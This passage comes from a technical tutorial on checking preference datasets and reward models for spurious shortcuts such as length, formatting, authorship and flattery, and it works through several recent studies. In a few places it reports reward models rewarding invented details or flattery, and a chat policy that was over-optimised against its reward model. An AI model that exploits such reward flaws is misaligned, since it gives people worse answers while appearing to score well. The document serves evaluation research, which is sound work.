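All three methods therefore depend on outside information. Ties need a judgement that two texts are equally good, DynaCF relies on the assumption that its rules preserve what matters in a response, and projection needs separate texts that differ only in the artifact. Lamparth and colleagues similarly say that separating the useful and spurious parts of a feature requires interventions, trusted labels or an assumption about what stays constant between datasets.

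New judgements from readers are the most direct source of such information about authorship. Comparisons between two answers by the same model teach a probe about quality, because authorship largely cancels out, while comparisons between human and machine answers show how much authorship should count. If readers choose the human answer in 60 of 100 such human-machine pairs, and authorship is the only feature, its best weight is log(60/40), or 0.41. Adding 1,000 of the old pairs, in which the human answer always wins, raises the weight to log(1,060/40), or 3.28. To keep the weight near 0.41, the developer would have to count the new judgements far more heavily than the old pairs, or leave the old pairs out.

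## How can a preference dataset be checked before training?

A simple check for artifacts is to train a classifier on input too limited to judge the responses properly, such as their lengths. If it can predict the label from the lengths alone, a reward model trained on the same pairs could also rely on length. A developer who finds an artifact before training can still rebuild the pairs or collect new labels.

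| Input to the classifier | What high accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Length of each response | One side tends to be longer |
| Counts of headings, list items, bold text and emoji | One side tends to have more formatting |
| Frequencies of function words | The sides differ in writing habits, or in content that affects these words |
| Name of the model or person behind each response | Some sources win more often than others |
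| Both responses without the prompt | Something marks the chosen response whatever the question was |

The developer should test each classifier on new prompts and compare it with the intended model on the same pairs. A classifier accuracy of 65% is worrying if the intended model reaches 66%, but much less so if the intended model reaches 90%. This comparison would have exposed the problem in the earlier two-feature example, where the marker of machine style alone did almost as well as both features together.

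### An audit of preferences about emotion

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions in the second version, and the two in each pair always come from different models. Without ties, that version has 1,625 pairs.

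The limited classifier is a logistic regression with 18 inputs. Four are based on the lengths of the two descriptions, and the other 14 record which model wrote each one. The researchers compared it with two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judges. One reads the descriptions, and the other also receives frames and sound from the video.

The scores use a weighted average of F1. For each possible answer (the first description is better, or the second is), precision P is the share of the judge's predictions of that answer that are right, and recall R is the share of pairs with that answer that the judge finds. Then

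F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

score = 100 × (share of pairs with answer 1 × F1 for answer 1 + share of pairs with answer 2 × F1 for answer 2)

This score differs from accuracy. The first description is preferred in 1,000 of the 1,625 pairs, so always choosing it would give 61.5% accuracy. But the F1 for the second answer would be 0, and the score would be 46.9, lower than the score of about 51 from random guessing.

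| Judge | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Pairs that reverse the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and source | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge with video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

Predicting the labels from length and source alone worked almost as well as using the fine-tuned judges, and source accounted for most of the result. The seven models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always choosing the response from the model with the higher win rate matched 66% of the labels. Shuffling the source names and retraining the source-only classifier lowered its score to 47.3.

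The fine-tuned judges don't receive the source names, but they could infer them from the text. A separate classifier using counts of words and word pairs identified which of the seven models wrote a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

The last column covers the 552 pairs in which the annotator preferred the description from the model that wins less often. On these pairs, the text judge picked the usual winner 79.7% of the time, and the judge with video and sound picked it 73.0% of the time. Video and sound made no clear difference on the 310 pairs of similar length either. Only the text judge was right on 38 of them, and only the other judge was right on 37.

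The low scores in the last column are hard to interpret because only one person labelled each pair, so some labels may be wrong. Suppose the usual winner's description is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators make a mistake in 20% of all pairs. The labels would then reverse the usual ranking in 32% of pairs, close to the 34% in EmoPrefer. Half of those reversals would be mistakes, so even a perfect judge would agree with only half of the labels in this group. The text judge agreed with about 20%, so mistakes at this rate could explain only part of its low score.

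Noisy labels can also make the gap between a limited classifier and a good judge look smaller than it is. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chat models, describes an experiment in which three people labeled each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when it was tested against one randomly selected label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three people agreed. Comparing a limited classifier with the intended model is therefore more informative on pairs with agreed labels.

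The first version of EmoPrefer has unanimous labels from three annotators, but only two models wrote its descriptions. Predictions based on length alone and on source alone each scored 79.7. Only one pair had descriptions of similar length, so the data can't separate the effect of length from that of source.

Some of the seven models may describe emotions more accurately, in which case the source name partly reflects accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that people's preferences are only about style. They also trained a text reward model with separate parts for length, source ranking and everything else, and penalised correlation between the last part and the other two. The last part scored 50.5, about the same as guessing, but they note that the penalty may have removed real differences in quality along with the shortcut.

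Some preference datasets are meant to capture style. If a reader likes posts with short sentences, a classifier that uses only sentence length should do well, and its success isn't a sign of bad data. The developer has to decide which features should matter before treating a classifier's success as a warning.

### How to build a source classifier

If a dataset records who wrote each response, the developer can calculate how often each source's responses are preferred. The developer can also use a source classifier to test whether a model could recognise the source from the text.

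Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark that tests whether search models can find the same mathematics problem in different words. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct matches by paraphrasing existing problems, and wrote near-misses by making small edits that change the problem.

The source classifier uses n-grams, which are short sequences of neighbouring words or characters. The researchers trained it to distinguish human-written problems from Qwen3 32B's rewrites of the same problems. Without this matching, the classifier could learn to distinguish topics instead. For example, if the human texts were mostly about geometry and the machine texts mostly about algebra, the word "triangle" would help predict the source.

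The researchers then tested the classifier on problems with no version in its training data. Rewrites of one problem often share names, numbers and phrases, so a random split could put near copies in both the training and test data. For a preference dataset, all responses to one prompt should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

It also helps to run the classifier again after removing headings, list marks and other formatting from the responses. If the source becomes hard to detect, cleaning up the formatting may be enough to fix the dataset. If it is still easy to detect, the classifier can identify the source from the wording alone.

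The results are given as AUC, the measure used earlier for machine-text detectors. For example, two machine texts might get machine scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two human texts might get 0.6 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in three of the four machine-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Human problems and language-model rewrites of them | 0.880 |
| The benchmark's paraphrases by Gemini, which was absent from the training data | 0.804 |
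| Rewrites made with an unrelated prompt | 0.676 |
| The benchmark's correct matches and its near-misses | 0.750 |

The second result shows that the classifier had learned more than the habits of one model. The third suggests that the prompt also affects how easy a rewrite is to detect. The last is the most relevant to preference data, because Gemini produced both the matches and the near-misses. Using one model for both sides doesn't make their style match if one side is a deep paraphrase and the other a lightly edited copy, because the paraphrase contains more of the model's own wording.

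Habibullah and colleagues also checked whether search models used this style difference by correlating each model's similarity scores with the classifier's machine-style scores. The correlation was 0.17 for a model trained on pairs made with the benchmark's own prompt, and at most 0.05 for the models that scored highest on the benchmark's hardest part. The scores of these top models hardly followed the style difference, although it was available to all the models.

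### Style checks on a personalised benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to keep a response's source from predicting its label. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that the user wants an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response with this list in its prompt and the rejected response under instructions to avoid those points.

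The researchers trained two style-only classifiers and tested them on new users. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, and the other used token and sentence counts, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and amount of punctuation. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
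| Length, vocabulary and punctuation | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

As a second check, Ma and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B to paraphrase every response while keeping its meaning. If reward models relied on Gemini's stock phrases, paraphrasing should have changed their accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across six existing reward models. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two checks, together with a comparison of word overlap, rule out stylistic shortcuts.

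The paraphrase test is good evidence that these reward models don't depend on exact wording, but the style-only results are less reassuring. The six reward models averaged between 59.5% and 68.0% on the original responses, so classifiers that couldn't see the content did about as well as many of them. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on pairs from the benchmark, but a preference probe trained on pairs like these would have it too.

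The style-only figures may understate the problem. The description suggests that the classifiers labelled each response separately, whereas a reward model compares two. If a classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, 65% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs.

A paraphrase can also keep a response's length, organisation and tone. Retraining the style-only classifiers on the paraphrased responses would show how much of the style difference remained. Another reason for caution about the small changes in accuracy is that, for three of the six models, the original accuracy listed in the paraphrase test differs by 5 to 7 points from the average in the paper's main results, which is more than paraphrasing changed any of them.

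Some of the style difference may result from the intended difference in content. In one example from the benchmark, the chosen answer encourages the user to talk to a supervisor, while the rejected one focuses on technical matters. Advice about people probably contains more pronouns, so function words could predict the label even if the answers did not otherwise differ in style.

A particularly useful check for personalised data is to have a model pick the chosen response without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash picked correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs without a user profile, and in 98% to 99% when it received the user's list of points. Ma and colleagues attribute its accuracy without a profile to an overlap between what individual users want and what makes an answer good in general. Their human ratings fit this explanation, since chosen responses averaged 4.89 to 4.97 out of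 5 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. A probe trained on such pairs could therefore become fairly accurate while learning little about individual users.

### Searching for surface features automatically

These checks can miss an unexpected artifact because someone has to choose the features for each one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that choice by showing GPT-4o small batches of unlabeled examples and asking for surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test for more than 300 words.

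A program then runs every pattern on the data and uses Fisher's exact test to find associations with the label that are unlikely to be due to chance. It corrects for the number of patterns, because testing hundreds of them would otherwise produce many false discoveries. Patterns that pass must pass again on the 30% of the data held out from the first test. In one full run on another dataset, using a model to propose and check patterns cost about $2.40.

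The researchers applied the search to RewardBench 2 and measured each association with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label with and without the feature. In the factuality part, responses with Markdown section headings were chosen 47% of the time, or at odds of 0.89 to 1. The odds ratio was 2.83, so responses without headings had odds of about 0.31 to 1, which means they were chosen about 24% of the time.

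| Part of the benchmark | Feature | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates passed | – | – |

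These associations need different interpretations. An apology often accompanies a refusal, which may be the correct response to an unsafe request. The mathematics phrase looks more like a habit of one of the models that wrote the answers, since it doesn't indicate whether the solution is right. The search can't distinguish such a habit from a feature of a correct response, and the researchers didn't test whether any reward model used the features.

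They did test whether models use such features in other tasks, by editing a feature out of a text without changing its correct label and measuring how much a trained model's prediction changed. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the search found ten features. The language model BERT relied on nine, but RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. One feature with an odds ratio of 10 had no clear effect on either model, although the test used only 27 examples and could have missed a small effect.

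On two datasets of film reviews, the features had average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 that the researchers could test significantly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "superb" express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. Removing a few such words may also change little because a review often contains several. Either way, a strong association in the data didn't show that the model depended on the feature.

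The search also can't find every shortcut, because tone, topic and many traces of authorship are hard to express as a short piece of code. A source classifier can combine thousands of such weak clues, so it is worth running even when the search finds nothing.

### Monitoring a dataset that keeps growing

A dataset can acquire new artifacts as developers add to it. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta monitors the data for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, whose model went through 15 versions. The team keeps a changing list of features, such as the number of emoji or a phrase like "I feel like". It compares how often these features appear in chosen and rejected responses, and in responses that the reward model accepts or rejects as examples for fine-tuning.

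The team also removes pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emoji. Like the length limit in the Olmo 3 data, this filter misses small differences that always run in the same direction. Comparing how often features appear in chosen and rejected responses can reveal such a pattern, so the two checks work better together.

The monitoring didn't prevent every problem from reaching users. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, then fell after Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data mixture. In week-long tests with users, version 12 lowered Meta's measure of engagement depth by 2.9%, but version 11 had raised it by 18.2%, so emoji alone don't explain the decline.

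Nie and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to training the policy too hard against the reward model. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from ordinary users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. Checking the preference pairs alone could not have revealed this difference, because it appeared only in the new policy's responses.

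## How can a trained probe or reward model be tested?

A probe can score well on held-out data from the same dataset by relying on a shortcut, as in the earlier X-ray example. A more informative test is to check whether the probe still picks the preferred response on pairs where one other feature, such as authorship or topic, no longer predicts the preference.

### Pairs from one source

A crossed test groups new pairs by who wrote each response. Readers judge every pair, so the preferred response can come from either source. The probe's figures in this table are illustrative, and the other two rows show what a detector that uses only authorship and a perfect judge would score.

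| Scorer | Human text preferred, machine text not | Machine text preferred, human text not | Both texts from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | 96% | 22% | 58% |
| Perfect detector of human authorship | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Perfect judge of preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 96% alone is misleading because the authorship detector and the perfect judge both score 100% on those pairs. When readers prefer the machine text, the probe is right only 22% of the time, so it usually picks the human text anyway. If the first two groups are the same size, the probe's accuracy across both is 59%, about the same as on pairs where both texts come from one source. But if people wrote the preferred text in 95% of the test pairs, the same probe would score 92%.

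The 58% is the most relevant figure for a developer who wants to rank drafts from a single model. With 200 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 65%, so the probe may barely beat guessing.

The labels in the middle group need extra care because mistakes can make up a large share of the labels that go against readers' usual choice, as in the earlier EmoPrefer example. It helps to keep only pairs on which several readers agree. The two texts in a middle-group pair may also be closer in quality, which could pull accuracy down towards 50% but not below it.

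The probe that Li and colleagues trained on human and machine captions, described earlier, is the closest real example. Testing it on more pairs of one human and one machine caption would probably not have revealed its failure on pairs in which models wrote both responses.

### Generators and topics absent from training

A probe that works on text by the models in its training data may still depend on their particular habits. Suppose its training pairs contain answers from models A, B and C. The developer can test it on judged pairs of answers from a new model, D. Lower accuracy might only mean that D's answers are harder to rank, so the developer should also train a second probe on the same number of pairs, including some from D. If the second probe does much better than the first on other pairs from D, the first had learned something specific to A, B and C.

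Passing this test doesn't rule out a general preference for human or machine writing. Habibullah and colleagues' source classifier, for example, also recognised text from a model absent from its training data. The crossed test is better at detecting such a preference.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on unseen topics in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They studied a language model's own choices between tasks, not readers' choices between texts. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for every task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. A linear probe then predicted the utility from the activations at the end of the task's prompt.

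The team divided the tasks into 14 topics, including mathematics, coding and fiction. They trained the probe on 13 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured utilities.

| Model | New tasks on familiar topics | Tasks on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

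The probes evidently learned more than a list of favourite topics. But the researchers pooled predictions from all the topics before calculating the correlation, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating the average utility of each unseen topic, even if it ranked tasks within a topic poorly. A developer who wants to rank responses to the same prompt should measure accuracy within each topic.

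Gilg and colleagues also retrained their probe with each of the five source datasets left out in turn. The cosine similarity between the new and original directions ranged from 0.705 to 0.959, and was lowest without Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some similarity is inevitable because both probes were trained on the remaining four datasets, but the range shows how much a single dataset can affect a probe.

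### Rewriting the style

Another way to test a reward signal is to change one feature of a response and compare the scores. To check whether a reward model favours formal language, a developer could have a language model rewrite informal answers formally. But the rewriting model may also correct typos or tidy the layout, and the change in score would include those effects.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for a rewriting model's unintended changes by rewriting every response twice, first to reverse the feature and then to restore it. The model produces both rewrites, so any change it always makes appears in both.

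One test of the method used film reviews, with typos added only to reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores to reviews with typos, but the first letter should not affect the score. The scores for one review are shown below.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

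Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points, although the typos are the likely cause. Comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. For a response y that has the feature, the estimate is

effect = R(second rewrite of y) − R(first rewrite of y)

where R is the reward. If y lacks the feature, the two terms swap places. Averaging over many responses gives the overall effect. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, estimates from single rewrites and from simple group averages became more wrong, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

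The estimate from rewriting twice is provably correct on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the reward must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption fails if, for example, the model makes answers longer when it adds formality and shorter when it removes it. The estimated effect of formality would then include the effect of length.

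On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent bias towards long answers may come from the evaluation data, in which longer answers also differ in other ways. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so most developers can afford the method.

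Double rewriting can measure the effect of specific habits, such as bullet points or stock openings. It can't directly measure a bias towards human authorship, because a machine writes both versions. Testing the effect of authorship as a whole still requires the crossed test.

### Changing the substance

A developer should also run the reverse test, which changes the substance and keeps the style. The edited negatives described earlier work for this if the probe was not trained on those edits. Suppose changing the style moves a score by 1.2 on average, while a factual error lowers it by only 0.3. If the effects are additive, a wrong answer in the favoured style will score 0.9 higher than a correct one in the other style. So, as with the altered captions described earlier, it is not enough for the probe to score each correct answer above its altered copy.

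### Do people share the reward model's taste?

Readers may care about style, so a score that changes with style can still be correct. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models with people on the same rewritten pairs. They used double rewriting to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided which version was better.

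A model's skew is how often it prefers the exaggerated version, and its miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Both measures are needed because a model and the human majority could each prefer the version with more jargon in 60 of 100 pairs and still disagree on as many as 80.

The four reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, which matched human preferences fairly well, with a miscalibration rate of about 15%. They preferred the longer version in only 60.1% of pairs, but disagreed with people more about length than about lists. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. Language models used as judges, tested with the same method, favoured responses that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

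All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, so the imbalance in the data doesn't fully explain why the models disagreed with people so often about jargon.

The rewrites sometimes changed more than one feature. In the paper's example of added length, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification", so the longer answer also contains more jargon. Double rewriting can't correct this, because the jargon appears only when the model adds length. A developer should have people check a sample of rewrites before attributing a change in score to one feature.

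Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

### Searching for unexpected artifacts

Ravuru and Srivastava, as described earlier, search a dataset for unexpected artifacts. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to look for them in a trained reward model. Their method needs only responses and their scores, so it would also work for a probe.

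The search starts with sampled responses and their rewards. A language model suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring responses, and another model rewrites responses to include or exclude each feature. The researchers keep features that raise the reward but make responses worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model then suggests variations on the best of these features, and the process repeats.

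One search began with a response that contained a typo and ended with a preference for extra spaces between words.

| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

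The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, was at the top of RewardBench 2 at the time. It also scored answers about fictitious events an average of 2.52 higher when they contained invented details, although the judge preferred such answers only 15.6% of the time.

To limit chance findings, the researchers used three rewriting models from different companies, corrected for the number of features and repeated the test on new prompts. Ten of the 17 final candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

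The judge was a language model, so people might disagree with some of its verdicts. The search works best when some sampled responses have the feature and others don't. Some of the artifacts, such as triple spaces between words, may never matter in practice because a policy is unlikely to produce them. Wang and colleagues still consider them worth finding, since it is hard to predict what a policy will do when developers train it to raise its reward.

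### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. The simplest is the same kind of probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which should get about 50% accuracy on new pairs. Training accuracy is not very informative by itself, because a probe with 2,048 weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on fewer than 2,048 pairs.

The developer should repeat every step, including the choice of layer, with the shuffled labels. If the developer tries 28 layers on 200 test pairs and reports the best result, that result would average about 57% accuracy even with random labels, assuming the layers' errors were independent. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues chose their layer using Multimodal RewardBench and tested transfer on other benchmarks.

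Shuffling removes every pattern from the labels, so it can't show whether a probe is good at learning the wrong pattern. Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose a more demanding baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In their control task, every word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

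| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend choosing probes with high selectivity.

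*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut, the position of a hidden state. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted, and states from earlier positions work more often. One control gives all the states at each position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels.

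A similar control for preference data could be based on which model wrote each answer. Suppose model A's answers beat model B's in 70% of pairs. If the developer shuffles the labels among these pairs, A still wins 70% of the time, but nothing else about the answers predicts the winner. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can reach about 70% accuracy on new pairs by always choosing A. If a probe trained on the real labels reaches 74%, it has gained only four points from anything besides which model wrote the answer.

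Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random tags don't resemble language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe ranked worst of those tested by selectivity but best by the paper's other evidence. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate a probe further. The crossed test gives more direct evidence about authorship.

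### Text embeddings and steering

A text-embedding baseline tests whether a probe needs the frozen model's activations. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-Embedding-8B embeddings to predict the same utilities. The activation probes did better for both Gemma and Qwen, and the gap widened on unseen topics. But embeddings can also contain information about quality or style, so outperforming the baseline doesn't prove that a probe has learned a preference.

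A harder version of the test changes the preference while keeping the task fixed. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to adopt an evil persona, then compared the probes' scores for harmful tasks with those for harmless tasks on the same topics. Positive figures mean the harmful tasks scored higher.

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
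| Text embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Both probes received the same conversations, but only the activation probe reversed its ranking to match the persona. The embedding probe can respond to some instructions, though, because it reversed its scores in another test when the prompt told the model to lie.

The researchers also tested whether Gemma uses the probe's direction to make choices. They added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called steering. Moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the chance that Gemma chose the steered task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

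Steering did not have a similar effect on Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities more accurately than Gemma's. In the experiment on judges described earlier, Maiya and colleagues also found that a direction could predict preferences without the model relying on it. Steering is most useful for finding out how a model makes choices. A probe that only has to rank finished texts can do so whether or not the frozen model uses its direction.

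### Best-of-N on the policy's own responses

A probe can pass tests on prepared pairs and still choose badly among a policy's own drafts. Li and colleagues, for example, trained two probes on different caption edits, and the two were almost equally accurate on one benchmark. On another benchmark, one of them was 6.4 points better at detecting invented details. That probe also picked more accurate captions than the main 8-billion-parameter probe, by 3.8 points, but was 2.9 points worse at picking answers to questions.

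Li and colleagues wanted to train a probe on errors that the policy actually makes, so they sampled captions and answers from the policies. They automatically checked the answers against the known correct ones and the captions with CHAIR, a measure based on mentions of objects absent from the photograph. They then trained a probe on 3,462 pairs, each containing a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of chosen captions that mentioned an absent object when each method chose from 16 captions. For comparison, the first column gives the percentage for captions that the policy writes by picking its most likely word at each step.

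| Photographs and policy | Most likely words | Probe trained on edited captions | Probe trained on verified errors | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2 billion parameters | 34.6 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |
| First set, 8 billion parameters | 37.4 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| Second set, 2 billion parameters | 36.2 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| Second set, 8 billion parameters | 40.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

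The probe trained on verified errors reduced the rate by an average of 5.1 points compared with the first column (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), about 17% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. When the researchers excluded all pairs from the second set of photographs from training, the probe still reduced the rate on that set by 4.1 points.

The same probe scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the edited-caption probe it replaced. A developer who used that benchmark to choose between them would have picked the probe that was worse at selecting captions. But the new probe did slightly better than the old one on the reasoning part of another benchmark (53.9% against 53.3%), so training on verified errors doesn't always lower benchmark scores.

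CHAIR both supplied the training labels for captions and measured the result, so the improvement is limited evidence that the captions got better overall. The probe learned to avoid captions that mention certain absent objects, but it may not have learned to avoid other errors, such as wrong colours, and it could have favoured less informative captions. Using a different measure of accuracy, or having people check the captions, would help test for these problems.

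Best-of-N tests also need simple baselines. For each of 500 hard questions about photographs, Li and colleagues compared several ways to choose among 16 answers from the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 64.8 |
| Most common answer | 66.8 |
| Highest log-likelihood under the 2-billion-parameter model | 76.0 |
| Probe on the 8-billion-parameter model | 74.0 |
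| Probe on the 2-billion-parameter model | 77.6 |
| Perfect selection | 88.4 |

The best probe beat choosing the most common answer by 10.8 points, but its lead over log-likelihood, which needs no training, could be due to chance. The larger model's probe did worse than the smaller model's, although it scored higher on VL-RewardBench. On two other sets of questions, choosing the most common answer worked better than using a probe.

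A random control matters just as much when the probe's choices become training data. Before further training, 44.6% of the smaller policy's captions mentioned an absent object. DPO on pairs picked by a probe lowered this to 39.0%. DPO on random pairs of the policy's own captions lowered it to 41.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the probe.

Preferences about writing rarely have an automatic check, so readers have to compare the probe's pick with a random draft without knowing which is which. If they prefer the probe's pick in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 69%, so confirming a modest improvement takes several hundred comparisons.

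### A short test sequence

The Best-of-N test comes last because it needs new judgements for each probe, whereas a developer can reuse most of the other test pairs.

| Test | Sign of failure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs from one source | Accuracy near 50% | The probe can't rank that source's responses, so it needs training pairs judged within the source |
| Pairs in which readers prefer the machine text to the human text | Accuracy well below 50% | Authorship outweighs preference |
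| Pairs from a new generator | A probe trained with that generator does much better | The probe relies on the habits of particular models |
| Pairs on an unseen topic | A large drop within the topic | The learned preference depends on subject matter |
| A change of style that readers don't mind | A large change in score | The probe rewards style for its own sake |
| A change of substance in the same style | Little change in score | The probe doesn't detect the error or gives it too little weight |
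| Labels shuffled within each combination of sources | Nearly the same accuracy as with real labels | Most of the accuracy comes from the source |
| A probe on text embeddings | Equal accuracy | The frozen model's activations add little |
| Best-of-N on the policy's own responses | Readers like the picks no more than random drafts | The training pairs differ too much from the choices the probe has to make |
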